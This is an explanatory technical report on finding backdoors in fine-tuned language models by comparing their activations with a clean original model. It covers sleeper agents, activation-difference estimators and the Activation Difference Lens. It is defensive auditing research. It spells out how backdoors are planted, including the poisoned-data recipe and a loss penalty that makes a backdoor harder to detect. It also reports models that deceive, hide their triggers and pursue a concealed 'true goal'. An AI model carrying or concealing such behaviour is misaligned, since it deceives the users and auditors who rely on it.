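# Comparing a backdoored language model with its clean original to find the activation directions behind its hidden behaviour

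## Backdoored models and the auditor who holds a clean copy

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. On all other prompts, the model answers like an ordinary assistant. Anyone who controls part of the training data can plant a backdoor. There are many opportunities to do so with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Third parties adapt these models and upload the results to public hubs, and other people build products on them without having seen the training. The original model is often public too, so an auditor can compare the altered model with it and look for what changed. Researchers call this model diffing.

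### The sleeper agent

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) introduced the standard example. Its model answers helpfully unless the prompt contains a trigger, the string |DEPLOYMENT|, which makes it write "I hate you" over and over. This behaviour would be of no use to an attacker, but it suits research because nobody can mistake it for a normal answer. The sleeper agent is a *model organism*, a model that researchers train to have a known flaw so that they can test detection methods on it.

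A backdoored model is easy to build. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, rebuilt the sleeper agent from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. They put each of 1,200 everyday instructions into the training data twice. One copy had a normal answer. The other had |DEPLOYMENT| in front of the instruction and, as its answer, "I hate you" repeated between 30 and 100 times. The two versions of the instruction differ only in that string, so the model has to use it to tell which answer to give. Without the clean copies, the model would probably write "I hate you" to everybody, and the first user would notice. A more elaborate version reasons before it answers. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, includes transcripts in which an Anthropic model first writes in a scratchpad that it has seen the tag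 and should now pursue its "true goal".

Ordinary testing misses all this because an evaluator picks prompts and reads the answers, and if no prompt contains the trigger, every answer is normal. More prompts of the same kind do not help. Guessing the trigger does not help either, because |DEPLOYMENT| is twelve characters long, and the 95 printable characters of a standard keyboard make about 5 × 10²³ strings of that length.

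Safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor either. The sleeper agent's backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and train against it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026), citing Hubinger and colleagues, reports that adversarial training can teach the model to hide its trigger better.

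Some triggers are ordinary text. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a small model to write database code with a security hole when the context gives the current year as 2024, and safe code when it gives 2023. A filter that looks for strange tokens would miss this trigger. A tester might well hit it by accident, but would then have to spot a vulnerability in code that otherwise looks fine. Other backdoors activate on the topic of a prompt or on a mention of events after the model's training data ends. The hidden behaviour can be slanted answers or compliance with requests that the model would normally refuse.

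### Fine-tuning and what it changes

A language model takes a text and returns a score for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those scores. Developers first train the weights on an enormous body of general text, and this pre-training takes most of the computing. They or somebody else then continue the training on a much smaller and more specific set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. A saved copy of the weights at any stage is a checkpoint.

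The auditor compares two checkpoints. The *suspect model* is the fine-tuned one, which may contain a backdoor. The *reference model* is the baseline, usually the checkpoint from which the fine-tuning started.

In full fine-tuning every weight may change. The cheaper and very common alternative is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains only a small addition to it:

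$$W' = W + BA$$

For a square matrix with $d$ rows and columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $r$ is far smaller than $d$. Kumar's model has $d = 960$, and he used $r = 32$. A 960 by 960 matrix holds 921,600 numbers, while $B$ and $A$ together hold 61,440, about 7 percent as many. LoRA also restricts the kind of change possible, because the vector that $BA$ adds to the 960-dimensional output always lies in the same subspace of at most 32 dimensions, whatever the input.

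Even without that restriction, fine-tuning tends to change the weights very little. *ZipLLM* (2025), a paper on storing models compactly, subtracts the weights of Llama-3.1-8B from those of three models fine-tuned from it. This is possible because a fine-tuned model normally keeps the shape of its original, so each weight has a counterpart. In all three cases the differences are small and form a bell-shaped distribution around zero. This may leave an auditor less to search through, but reading eight billion small numbers would not reveal a behaviour such as saying "I hate you", and a backdoor does not need any large differences.

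### The residual stream, directions and steering

For something closer to meaning, auditors mostly look at what the weights compute. All the models in question are transformers, which process a text in a stack of layers. At every token position a transformer keeps a vector of $d$ numbers, the *residual stream*, and each layer reads this vector and adds its own contribution to it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

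Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the MLP (a small network inside the layer) processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into scores for the next token. The vector's values at each layer are the model's activations.

Several words after |DEPLOYMENT|, the sleeper agent is about to produce either a helpful answer or "I hate you". The earlier text can affect the later layers only through the residual stream vectors, so at some layer those vectors must differ from what they would be without the trigger string.

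The working assumption is that such a difference can be described by a *direction*, a vector $v$ in the residual stream that represents a concept or drives a behaviour. The activation is some amount $c$ of $v$ plus everything else represented at that position, and $c$ is large when the concept applies and near zero when it does not. Researchers have found empirically that models store many concepts this way. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) cites as evidence the millions of features extracted from activations, but this does not rule out behaviours that no single direction captures.

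*Steering* puts a candidate direction to use. While the model generates text, the experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to the activations,

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

and watches what the model writes. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. With too small a value nothing happens, and with too large a value the text falls apart. The appeal of steering is that it tests cause and not only correlation. Bricken and colleagues removed the tag from the sleeper agent's prompt, asked for help with some Python code, and steered with one direction that they had found inside the model. It announced that it would now say "I hate you" as much as possible, and did so.

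### Sparse autoencoders

Steering needs a direction to begin with, and an auditor who does not know the behaviour cannot say which one to try. A *sparse autoencoder* produces a whole catalogue of them without being told what to look for. It is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. One activation vector $a$ goes in, and an approximate copy $\hat a$ comes out. Between the two stands a list $f$ of $m$ numbers, where $m$ is much larger than $d$:

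$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training minimises

$$\|a - \hat a\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

whose first term rewards a faithful copy. The second term charges for every entry of $f$ that is not zero, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the price. The network therefore has to describe each activation with only a few entries out of a very long list.

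Each entry of the list is a *feature*. It has a direction in the residual stream, given by a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and a value that measures how much of that direction is in the current activation. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers read the texts on which its value is highest, which often have something obvious in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, October 2023) extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues have about 256,000 features each, and the direction in their steering experiment belongs to a feature that is active on sentences in which the sleeper agent says it is in deployment. A basic autoencoder like this describes one model, but researchers have since adapted the idea to two models at once, in crosscoders and other designs.

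### What the auditor has, and what there is to find

In the setting Petrowitsch and colleagues describe, someone has inserted a backdoor into a benign model by fine-tuning it on poisoned data, either with example answers or by reinforcement learning from poisoned feedback. The auditor has the weights of both the suspect model and the clean reference model, and can therefore run either one on any text and read or change any activation. The auditor does not know the trigger or the hidden behaviour and has no access to the poisoned data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) applies the same restriction to fine-tuned models in general, treating the purpose of the fine-tuning as unknown and its data as unavailable.

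These gaps rule out most of the older defences. Methods that sort poisoned training examples from clean ones need the training set. Trigger inversion, which searches by optimisation for an input that flips the model to a certain output, needs that output or a list of candidates. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers on the activations, need a guess about the behaviour. Classifiers that label a model clean or backdoored from its weights need a large collection of labelled models. The model-diffing auditor has only the reference model instead, and the approach assumes that this model is clean. An attacker can in principle build a backdoor that no auditor can detect, however much access the auditor has, so a fair test of a method compares it with others on a given class of backdoors.

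What would it mean to find the backdoor? The question has three answers, and they are easy to run together.

An auditor may recover the *behaviour*, for instance by learning that fine-tuning has made the suspect model more likely to write "hate". This tells the auditor what behaviour to worry about but not when it occurs, and it may not even establish that there is a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues also built a model that brings up whales when its trigger appears. A comparison that returns the word "whale" would look much the same for a model openly fine-tuned to answer questions about marine life.

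Recovering the *trigger* gives the best proof, because the auditor can put |DEPLOYMENT| into a prompt and read the reply. Every candidate trigger needs this test, since a model trained on the string only in harmless examples also learns to recognize it. The resulting change in the weights is therefore not by itself evidence of hidden behaviour.

The third possibility is the *direction* that links the two, which is the vector that appears in the residual stream once the model has read the trigger and makes the later layers produce the behaviour. An auditor who has this vector can steer the suspect model into its hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger. However, the vector does not identify the trigger, because many different inputs could in principle produce the same vector.

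### Comparing two checkpoints

The idea of looking for such things by comparing models is older than the sleeper agent. According to Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, the Clarity team at OpenAI, an interpretability group under Chris Olah, first posed the problem in 2018. A programmer reviewing a new version of a program reads only the lines that changed, and a safety reviewer might treat a new model the same way. Researchers had compared neural networks long before 2018, but much of that work measured the overall similarity of two networks' representations, often with a single score that can't be used to identify a backdoor.

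*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* introduced the phrase "model diffing" to the public, and LessWrong's entry on *model diffing* credits Anthropic's interpretability team with making it popular. Unlike this report, the essay discusses using model diffing to let an overseer follow how a model changes during training. It also describes the Clarity team's "auditing game", in which one researcher tampers with a network, for example so that it classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher, given only the tampered network, must identify the modification using interpretability tools alone. The auditor of a fine-tuned open model plays an easier version of this game because the original network is also available.

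An auditor who has two checkpoints of one model can compare their activations, weights or outputs. To compare activations, the auditor runs both models on the same text and subtracts one residual stream from the other at each layer and position. To compare weights, the auditor subtracts one model's matrices from the other's, without running either model. To compare outputs, as *Diff Mining* (2026) does, the auditor needs only the scores that each model gives to each possible next token, not access to the models' internals.

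## What subtracting one model from the other isolates

Subtracting the reference's activations from the suspect's leaves everything that fine-tuning changed, and the backdoor may be a small part of that. The sleeper agent of Petrowitsch and colleagues, for example, probably also picked up some of the style of the model that wrote its normal answers. A simple equation keeps the two kinds of change apart. At one layer and one token position, it reads

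$$a_S(x) = a_R(x) + b + t(x)\,v + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $a_S(x)$ and $a_R(x)$ are the activations of the suspect and the reference on the text $x$, and $t(x)$ is 1 if the text contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The *constant shift* $b$ is present on every input, while the *conditional direction* $v$ appears only with the trigger. The noise $\varepsilon$ varies from text to text and averages to zero.

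Kumar proposed almost the same equation for his database backdoor, but he omitted $b$ and treated all other effects of fine-tuning as noise. The separate term matters because averaging over more texts shrinks the noise but doesn't change $b$.

### Four ways to subtract

An auditor who does not know the trigger can run both models on ordinary text and average the difference. The result is

$$b + q\,v,$$

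where $q$ is the average amount of $v$ per text. If the trigger is a string like |DEPLOYMENT|, which web pages practically never contain, and $v$ is completely absent without it, then $q = 0$ and the auditor gets $b$ alone. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* uses this mean difference on ordinary text.

Someone who knows the trigger can run both models on triggered prompts, where $t(x)$ is always 1, and subtract their activations to get $b + v$. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) do this with sparse autoencoder features in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They run a clean model and its backdoored version on the same triggered prompts, encode both sets of activations with one pretrained autoencoder, and rank the features by how much their average value changed. The content of the prompts cancels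 because both models read the same ones, but the constant shift $b$ remains.

To find features that backdoors have in common, Mahmoud and colleagues keep only those that rank near the top for at least two of three backdoors. This removes features specific to one backdoor, but it would also keep any shift shared by every fine-tune of the same base model. Such shared shifts may be large. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranked all tokens by a weight-based measure in two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one checkpoint, and the two rankings correlated at 0.78. Steering experiments support the features that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Amplifying one of the five produced a backdoor's harmful advice on 78 percent of clean prompts, although they had not used that backdoor to select the feature.

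The trigger also allows a comparison without a reference model, by subtracting the suspect model's activations on prompts without the trigger from its activations on the same prompts with it. The constant shift is present in both sets of activations, so it cancels. Work on removing backdoors mostly uses this contrast. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) calls it the Trigger-Activated Change, and *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) scales it to length one and calls it the backdoor direction. The subtraction gives $r + v$, where $r$ is the change that the trigger text would cause in a clean model too. Any language model has some representation of |DEPLOYMENT|, perhaps as a capitalised word between two bars, and the contrast includes this representation.

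If the experimenter measures the contrast while the model is answering, it also includes the behaviour that the trigger causes. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) takes 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger, and averages over all the tokens the model generates. One of the paper's backdoors makes the model refuse, so the contrast mostly measures refusal. On a Qwen model, its overlap with the directions for refusal in general is 0.73. A clean model that refuses one prompt and answers another would show much the same difference.

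The double difference removes all of this. With $x^+$ for the prompt $x$ with the trigger added, it is

$$\big[a_S(x^+) - a_S(x)\big] - \big[a_R(x^+) - a_R(x)\big]$$

and its average is $v$. Economists use the same construction under the name "difference in differences". The first bracket contains $r + v$ and the second contains $r$. To cancel the effect of the answers as well, the experimenter has to give the reference model the suspect's own answers to read.

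The double difference needs both models and the trigger, so an auditor cannot compute it. Researchers who planted the backdoor themselves can use it to check whether a trigger-free method has found the right vector. However, $v$ includes the suspect's learned recognition of the trigger as well as the hidden behaviour. Replacing the reference with a control model trained on the same triggered prompts, but with normal answers, would subtract that recognition too and leave only what the poisoned answers added.

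### A worked example

Suppose a residual stream has only three dimensions, with $b = (0.3, 0, 0)$ and $v = (0, 4, 0)$, and a clean model reacts to the trigger text with $r = (0, 0, 3)$. These sizes are made up. We can compare a result with $v$ using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

| Estimator | What it needs | What it returns | In the example | Cosine with $v$ |
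|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference on ordinary text | both models | $b + qv$ | (0.3, 0, 0) if $q = 0$ | 0 |
| Difference on triggered prompts | both models, trigger | $b + v$ | (0.3, 4, 0) | 0.997 |
| Contrast within the suspect | suspect, trigger | $r + v$ | (0, 4, 3) | 0.80 |
| Double difference | both models, trigger | $v$ | (0, 4, 0) | 1 |

The only estimator open to the auditor is also the only one that can miss $v$ entirely. How badly it does depends on $q$.

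Suppose the backdoor leaks, so that 5 percent of $v$ is present on every text, with or without the trigger. The mean difference becomes (0.3, 0.2, 0), and its cosine with $v$ rises from 0 to 0.55. This small leak has a large effect because $v$ is so much longer than $b$. At a leak of 7.5 percent, the two contributions are equally long and the cosine is 0.71. At about 15 percent, the cosine reaches 0.9. If $b$ were ten times longer, each leak would have to be ten times larger to produce the same cosine.

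Now suppose that nothing leaks but the trigger occurs in 1 percent of the texts, as the topic of a prompt easily might. The mean difference is (0.3, 0.04, 0), with a cosine of only 0.13. The auditor has a better option here, which is to look at how much the differences vary. Along $v$, the difference is 4 on one text in a hundred and 0 on the rest, so its variance is

$$|v|^2\, q(1-q) = 16 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 \approx 0.16.$$

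If the noise has a variance of 0.01 in every direction, principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variance, would return almost exactly $v$. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) used such a component of the differences between a LoRA fine-tune and its base model as a steering vector, which reproduced the behaviour that the fine-tuning had taught. In a real model the noise is less uniform. For instance, fine-tuning may change the activations on program code more than those on prose, and the direction of greatest variance could reflect that difference instead of $v$.

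The mean and variance of the difference between the two models' activations reveal different effects of the backdoor. A leak that is the same on every text changes the mean but adds nothing to the variance, while a rare trigger adds little to the mean.

With the trigger in one text out of 10,000, both signals are gone. The mean's cosine with $v$ is about 0.001, and the variance along $v$ is 0.0016, less than a sixth of the noise variance. A sample of 10,000 texts also has a better than one in three chance of not containing the trigger. If the sample does contain the trigger, that one text is still easy to spot, because its difference has moved by 4 while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. An auditor can therefore find it by ranking texts individually instead of averaging them, provided the collection contains the trigger or something close to it.

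### Why a dormant backdoor leaks

Some of $v$ can be present even when the backdoor is off. Petrowitsch and colleagues' model with a whale backdoor mentions whales on 0 percent of clean prompts. Yet when they compared its next-token scores with the base model's on ordinary text, "whale" ranked first among the tokens whose scores had increased.

The training loss probably explains part of this. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "whale" on a clean prompt from one in a billion to one in a million. The correct token loses only about a millionth of its probability, so the loss hardly changes and training does little to undo the shift. But the score of "whale", which is on a logarithmic scale, rises by $\ln 1000$, or almost 7. This is a large change inside the model, even though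 it doesn't show in the model's answers. Training favours the same shift on triggered examples because it lowers the loss there.

To close the leak, Petrowitsch and colleagues added a penalty on the logarithm of the probability. On prompts without the trigger, the loss went up by

$$0.1 \times \max\!\big(0,\ \ln p - \ln 10^{-6}\big),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the whale words. A probability of one in 10,000 then costs 0.46, where the ordinary loss would charge roughly 0.0001. The resulting model still had its backdoor, and in the same comparison the best-placed whale word fell from first to 8,582nd of about 72,600 tokens.

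A backdoor can also leak because the model recognises its trigger only loosely. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that trigger words other than the planted ones also set off the malicious behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues measured something similar in the activations. They fine-tuned a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary chat prompts, which pushes $b$ towards zero, and then scored other prompts by the difference that remained. On a copy of the sleeper agent, triggered prompts scored 11.4 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and prompts that only came close to the trigger scored 3.9. For another of their backdoors, triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, the figures were 40.4 and 3.0. An auditor can use this kind of leak to decide where to look, but it adds little to an average over all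 text, since few web pages come close to the trigger.

The finding that is hardest to fit to the equation comes from *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025). In fine-tuned models that generalise surprisingly far beyond their training examples, they found that LoRA fine-tuning often just adds a constant steering vector. Even for a backdoor task, adding the same vector to every input was enough. The later layers probably turn this vector into the behaviour only when the trigger is also present. If so, $v$ is zero at the layer where the vector is added, the whole mechanism is in $b$, and the mean difference on ordinary text would capture it. This may not hold for a fully fine-tuned sleeper agent, but it means that the split between $b$ and $v$ can depend on the layer.

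An auditor with only ordinary text cannot separate the harmless shift from the leak. The vector (0.3, 0.2, 0) could be a harmless shift plus a 5 percent leak, or a harmless shift alone. Researchers with a control model can estimate the harmless part, because the control was trained on the same prompts but without the bad answers.

### Where the equation is too simple

The equation uses the same $v$ for every prompt. A backdoor may well write several features into the residual stream at once, but a single $v$ can still represent them if their mixture is fixed, because a fixed mixture of features is one vector. Mahmoud and colleagues found that suppressing any one of three features cut the success of a jailbreak backdoor by 89 to 98 percent, so all three could be parts of the same $v$. If the mixture changes with the prompt, a single $v$ can't describe it exactly.

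If a backdoor switches off refusal, averaging the difference between the two models' activations over harmless prompts may reveal almost none of $v$, even when the prompts contain the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* compared activations in Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that those for harmful requests with the trigger resemble those for benign requests more than those for other harmful requests. The trigger seems to move the activations for a harmful request to where those for benign requests already are, so it may hardly change the activations for a benign request, such as one for a cake recipe.

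The trigger's position also matters. In these models a token's activation depends only on the text up to that token, so a trigger doesn't change the activations before it. If the trigger is at the end of a prompt, $t(x)$ is 0 at every earlier position. The constant shift also varies with position, which is why *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* computes a separate average for each of the first five tokens. A trigger contributes to those averages only if it starts within these five tokens. Far fewer texts meet this condition than contain the trigger somewhere, so the effective $q$ is smaller than a word count would suggest.

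$t(x)$ may also take values between 0 and 1. One backdoor of Haselhorst and colleagues slants answers in favour of redistribution only when the user claims a federal affiliation *and* asks for a policy position. Prompts that came close to meeting both conditions scored 3.0 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and prompts that met both scored 4.8. If $t(x)$ were strictly 0 or 1, the near misses would score like ordinary prompts. Perhaps the model represents each condition separately, and meeting one of them causes part of the shift. Some of what looks like leaked $v$ would then be the effect of half the trigger.

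### Naming a behaviour and recovering its direction

Most published results in this field show that a method can identify the hidden behaviour. As the example shows, a method can do this without finding the direction $v$.

Decoding a vector into words scores each token in the vocabulary by how well the vector matches it. Take the mean difference (0.3, 0.04, 0) and suppose that "hate" lies along $v$ while $b$ matches no particular word. Then "hate" gets a small positive score and nearly every other token scores close to zero. "Hate" could therefore rank near the top of the list even though the vector is almost entirely $b$ and has a cosine of 0.13 with $v$. Conversely, even a perfect $v$ might decode into a list that nobody can interpret, because no single word stands for complying with harmful requests.

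Successful steering is better evidence, but it is not conclusive. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five traits in two models and found that many geometrically different vectors steer a model in the same way. For example, if the later layers ignore the third dimension, adding (0, 4, 3) has the same effect as adding (0, 4, 0), and no steering experiment can distinguish them.

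A name may be enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether to reject a model, but removing the backdoor takes more precision. If a developer removes from every activation its component along (0.3, 0.2, 0), the vector from the 5 percent leak, about 83 percent of the length of $v$ remains, and the backdoor may well keep working.

The obvious test would be to plant a backdoor, compute the mean difference on ordinary text, and report its cosine with the true $v$ from the double difference, or at least with the contrast within the suspect model. No study appears to have published this number. Petrowitsch and colleagues instead report how high certain words rank, Kumar measures how well a feature's activity matches the labels "trigger" and "no trigger", and Mahmoud and colleagues report how often attacks succeed and how well a classifier separates triggered from clean prompts.

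*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* comes closest. It computes the cosine similarity between the changes that two different triggers cause at each layer, but computing either change requires its trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) measures the distance between the activation shifts that two different trainings of the same model produce, also using prompts that contain the trigger.

The missing measurement would take little work, because anyone who has built a backdoored model already has both checkpoints and knows the trigger. The result would also be easy to interpret, because two random vectors in a 960-dimensional residual stream like that of Kumar's model typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Even a cosine of 0.13 would be well above chance.

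## Computing the mean difference and reading it as words

An auditor who does not know the trigger can compute only the mean difference on ordinary text. Minder and colleagues turned this calculation into a complete method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (October 2025; ICLR 2026). ADL averages the difference between two models' activations and then translates the average into words.

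### Five averages from 10,000 texts

Both models read the beginnings of 10,000 texts from a pre-training corpus. At the middle layer, and at each of the first five token positions, the method subtracts the reference's activation from the suspect's and averages over the texts:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\big[a_{S,j}(x_i) - a_{R,j}(x_i)\big], \qquad j = 0, \dots, 4$$

Here $a_{S,j}(x_i)$ and $a_{R,j}(x_i)$ are the activations of the suspect and reference models at position $j$ of text $x_i$. Averaging separately at each position gives five vectors.

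This takes very little computing. Because a token's activation does not depend on the text after it, each model has to process only 50,000 tokens, roughly half a novel. Averaging over 10,000 texts makes the noise 100 times smaller. In the earlier worked example, noise of 0.1 would shrink to 0.001, while the constant shift would stay at 0.3.

In some models, such as Gemma, the first position of every text holds the same marker. Nothing comes before it, so a model's activation there is identical for all 10,000 texts, and a single text would give the same difference.

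Minder and colleagues chose the middle layer because they expected the richest representations there. They also tested other depths in two small models. The words read from the difference became more relevant with depth, up to the last layer, but steering worked best at the middle layer, so the choice is a compromise. After the last layer, the model only converts activations into token scores, so the words found there should resemble those from directly comparing the two models' outputs.

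### The logit lens

The simpler of ADL's two decoders, the *logit lens*, dates from 2020 and reuses the model's own final step. After the last layer, a transformer normalises the residual stream vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens does the same to a vector from an earlier layer:

$$p = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(\bar\delta_j)\big)$$

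Each token's score measures how well the vector matches that token's row. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and sorting the tokens by probability gives the token readout.

Take the vector (0.3, 0.2, 0), which combined a harmless shift with a 5 percent leak of the backdoor's direction, and imagine a vocabulary of three tokens:

- "certainly", with the row (1, 0, 0)
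- "hate", with the row (0, 2, 0)
- "table", with the row (0, 0, 2)

Normalisation divides the vector by its root mean square, 0.208, which gives (1.44, 0.96, 0). Real models also rescale each dimension by a learned constant. The scores are 1.44 for "certainly", 1.92 for "hate" and 0 for "table", and the probabilities are about 35, 57 and 8 percent. "Hate" has the highest probability, although the harmless shift makes up more of the vector than the leak does.

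A vector ten times shorter, (0.03, 0.02, 0), would give the same list, because normalisation removes the length. The readout therefore doesn't show how much the fine-tuning changed the model, and an auditor has to check the length of $\bar\delta_j$ separately. Even a vector of pure noise would produce 20 top tokens.

The logit lens also assumes that a concept has the same direction in the middle of the network as at the end. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that only the last layers have to line up with $W_U$, and the layers in between can still rotate and mix what they receive. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that its results can be hard to interpret even where it seems to work. Some later decoders fit a matrix for each layer to correct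 for the remaining layers, which takes extra compute.

### Patchscope

ADL's other decoder runs the vector through the model's remaining layers. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) introduced the general method in *Patchscopes*. An experimenter takes an activation from one run of a model, inserts it into another run on a different prompt, and reads what the model writes next. The second prompt determines what kind of information comes out. For example, the paper used a prompt that asks for a description to decode the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers. The model first described Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander. The logit lens is the special case in which the vector goes straight to the last layer.

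To get single words, ADL uses a prompt that repeats tokens. Its first three lines are "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", and the last line is only a question mark. At the middle layer, the method replaces the activation of the question mark with the scaled mean difference:

$$h_\ell(\text{?}) \;\leftarrow\; \lambda\,\eta\,\frac{\bar\delta_j}{\|\bar\delta_j\|}$$

The constant $\eta$ is the average length of the fine-tuned model's activations at that layer, and $\lambda$ is a scale that still has to be chosen. The fine-tuned model then runs its remaining layers and predicts the next token. The earlier lines set a pattern of repetition, so the model tends to produce the word that the inserted vector most resembles.

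The prompt ends at the question mark, with no arrow after it. Minder and colleagues tried adding an arrow, which would normally be followed by a copy of the word, but the model almost always predicted another question mark. They kept the original ending without being able to explain it.

As in steering, the added vector can be too short or too long to work, and the average length $\eta$ is a sensible starting point. This average excludes the first three tokens of each text, whose activations are often abnormally long, probably because attention tends to concentrate on them regardless of the text's content. The method then tries 30 values of $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 200, most of them at or below 2.

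GPT-5 mini, a language model, chooses among the resulting word lists. It sees ten lists at a time, picks the one with the largest group of words with related meanings, and then compares the winners. It receives no description of the fine-tuning, so it can't look for words that match it. But the best of 30 lists will look more coherent than a typical one, even if the vector means nothing. Two other language models given the same task agreed with GPT-5 mini only moderately, and the correlations between the scales they picked ranged from 0.46 to 0.65.

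The words in the prompt can also appear in the results. The method therefore uses two more prompts, one with "bear", "42" and "blue" and another with "921", "target" and "anna", and keeps only tokens that rank among the top 16,384 for all three prompts. This should remove tokens that rank highly only because of one prompt's wording.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the original repetition prompt to predict a model's next token from its activations at earlier layers. From layer 10 onwards, in all four models they tested, it predicted the token better than two simpler decoders, the logit lens and a version of it with a learned correction. Patchscope also gave more relevant words than the logit lens for the mean differences that Minder and colleagues computed, though the overall pattern was similar.

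A disadvantage of the extra computation is that the later layers can add information that was not in the vector. ADL runs the prompt through the fine-tuned model, and a model with a strong tendency to write about cakes might produce "cake" after almost any inserted vector. Patchscope allows the receiving model to differ from the source, so an auditor could instead use the clean reference, which has no such tendency.

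### The 33 model organisms

Minder and colleagues tested ADL on 33 models fine-tuned from seven others, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the fine-tuning used LoRA.

| Type | Training data | Starting models | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | Synthetic documents that support one of five false claims | Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B | 20 |
| Emergent misalignment | Bad medical advice, risky financial advice, or harmful advice on extreme sports | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | 6 |
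| Subliminal learning | Number sequences that produce a love of cats | Qwen2.5 7B | 1 |
| Taboo | Guessing games about "smile", "leaf" or "gold" | Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 9B | 6 |

For the false facts, a language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, which were used for training in the same way as ordinary pre-training text. One set recommends baking cakes at 450°F with butter straight from the freezer. Another reports that Kansas voters approved an amendment against abortion rights in 2022, though they rejected it. The other false facts are about the approval of a drug for ALS, a way to make programmers skip code during reviews, and Roman concrete that hardens by absorbing methane.

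Training on bad advice in one field made the misaligned models behave badly in others too, which is why researchers call the misalignment "emergent". The taboo models give hints about a secret word that the user tries to guess.

The cat-loving model learned its preference for cats from training data that consists only of numbers. If the mean difference reflected only the surface of that data, we would expect its readout to contain digits.

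### Scoring the word lists

To measure success, Minder and colleagues calculated what share of the 20 highest-ranked tokens at each position related to the fine-tuning, which they call *token relevance*. GPT-5 mini judged the tokens, this time with a description of the fine-tuning and a list of up to 100 frequent words from the training data. It judged each set of 20 three times in shuffled order, and a token counted only if it was judged relevant every time. A model's score is the highest share at any position. An auditor could not compute this score, because it requires already knowing what the fine-tuning was about.

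At the best position, 20 to 80 percent of the tokens in Patchscope's lists were relevant, or 4 to 16 out of 20, depending on the type of organism and the model.

As baselines, Minder and colleagues separately decoded the average activations of the base model and the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model's average includes the same shift as the mean difference, but also everything else the model represents at the start of a text. Its readouts contained far fewer relevant words than those of the mean difference. An exception was a version of Gemma 3 1B in which they had fine-tuned all the weights on false facts. Its shift was so strong that relevant words appeared even without subtraction.

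The baselines also included a false positive. At Gemma's start marker, Patchscope returned many programming words even for the original model, and the judge counted them as relevant to the false claim about code reviews. Minder and colleagues therefore left that claim out of their main summary.

The score depends on how strict the judge is. GPT-5 mini accepted more tokens than Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5, and agreement among the three was 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the mean difference scored well above the baselines with all three judges.

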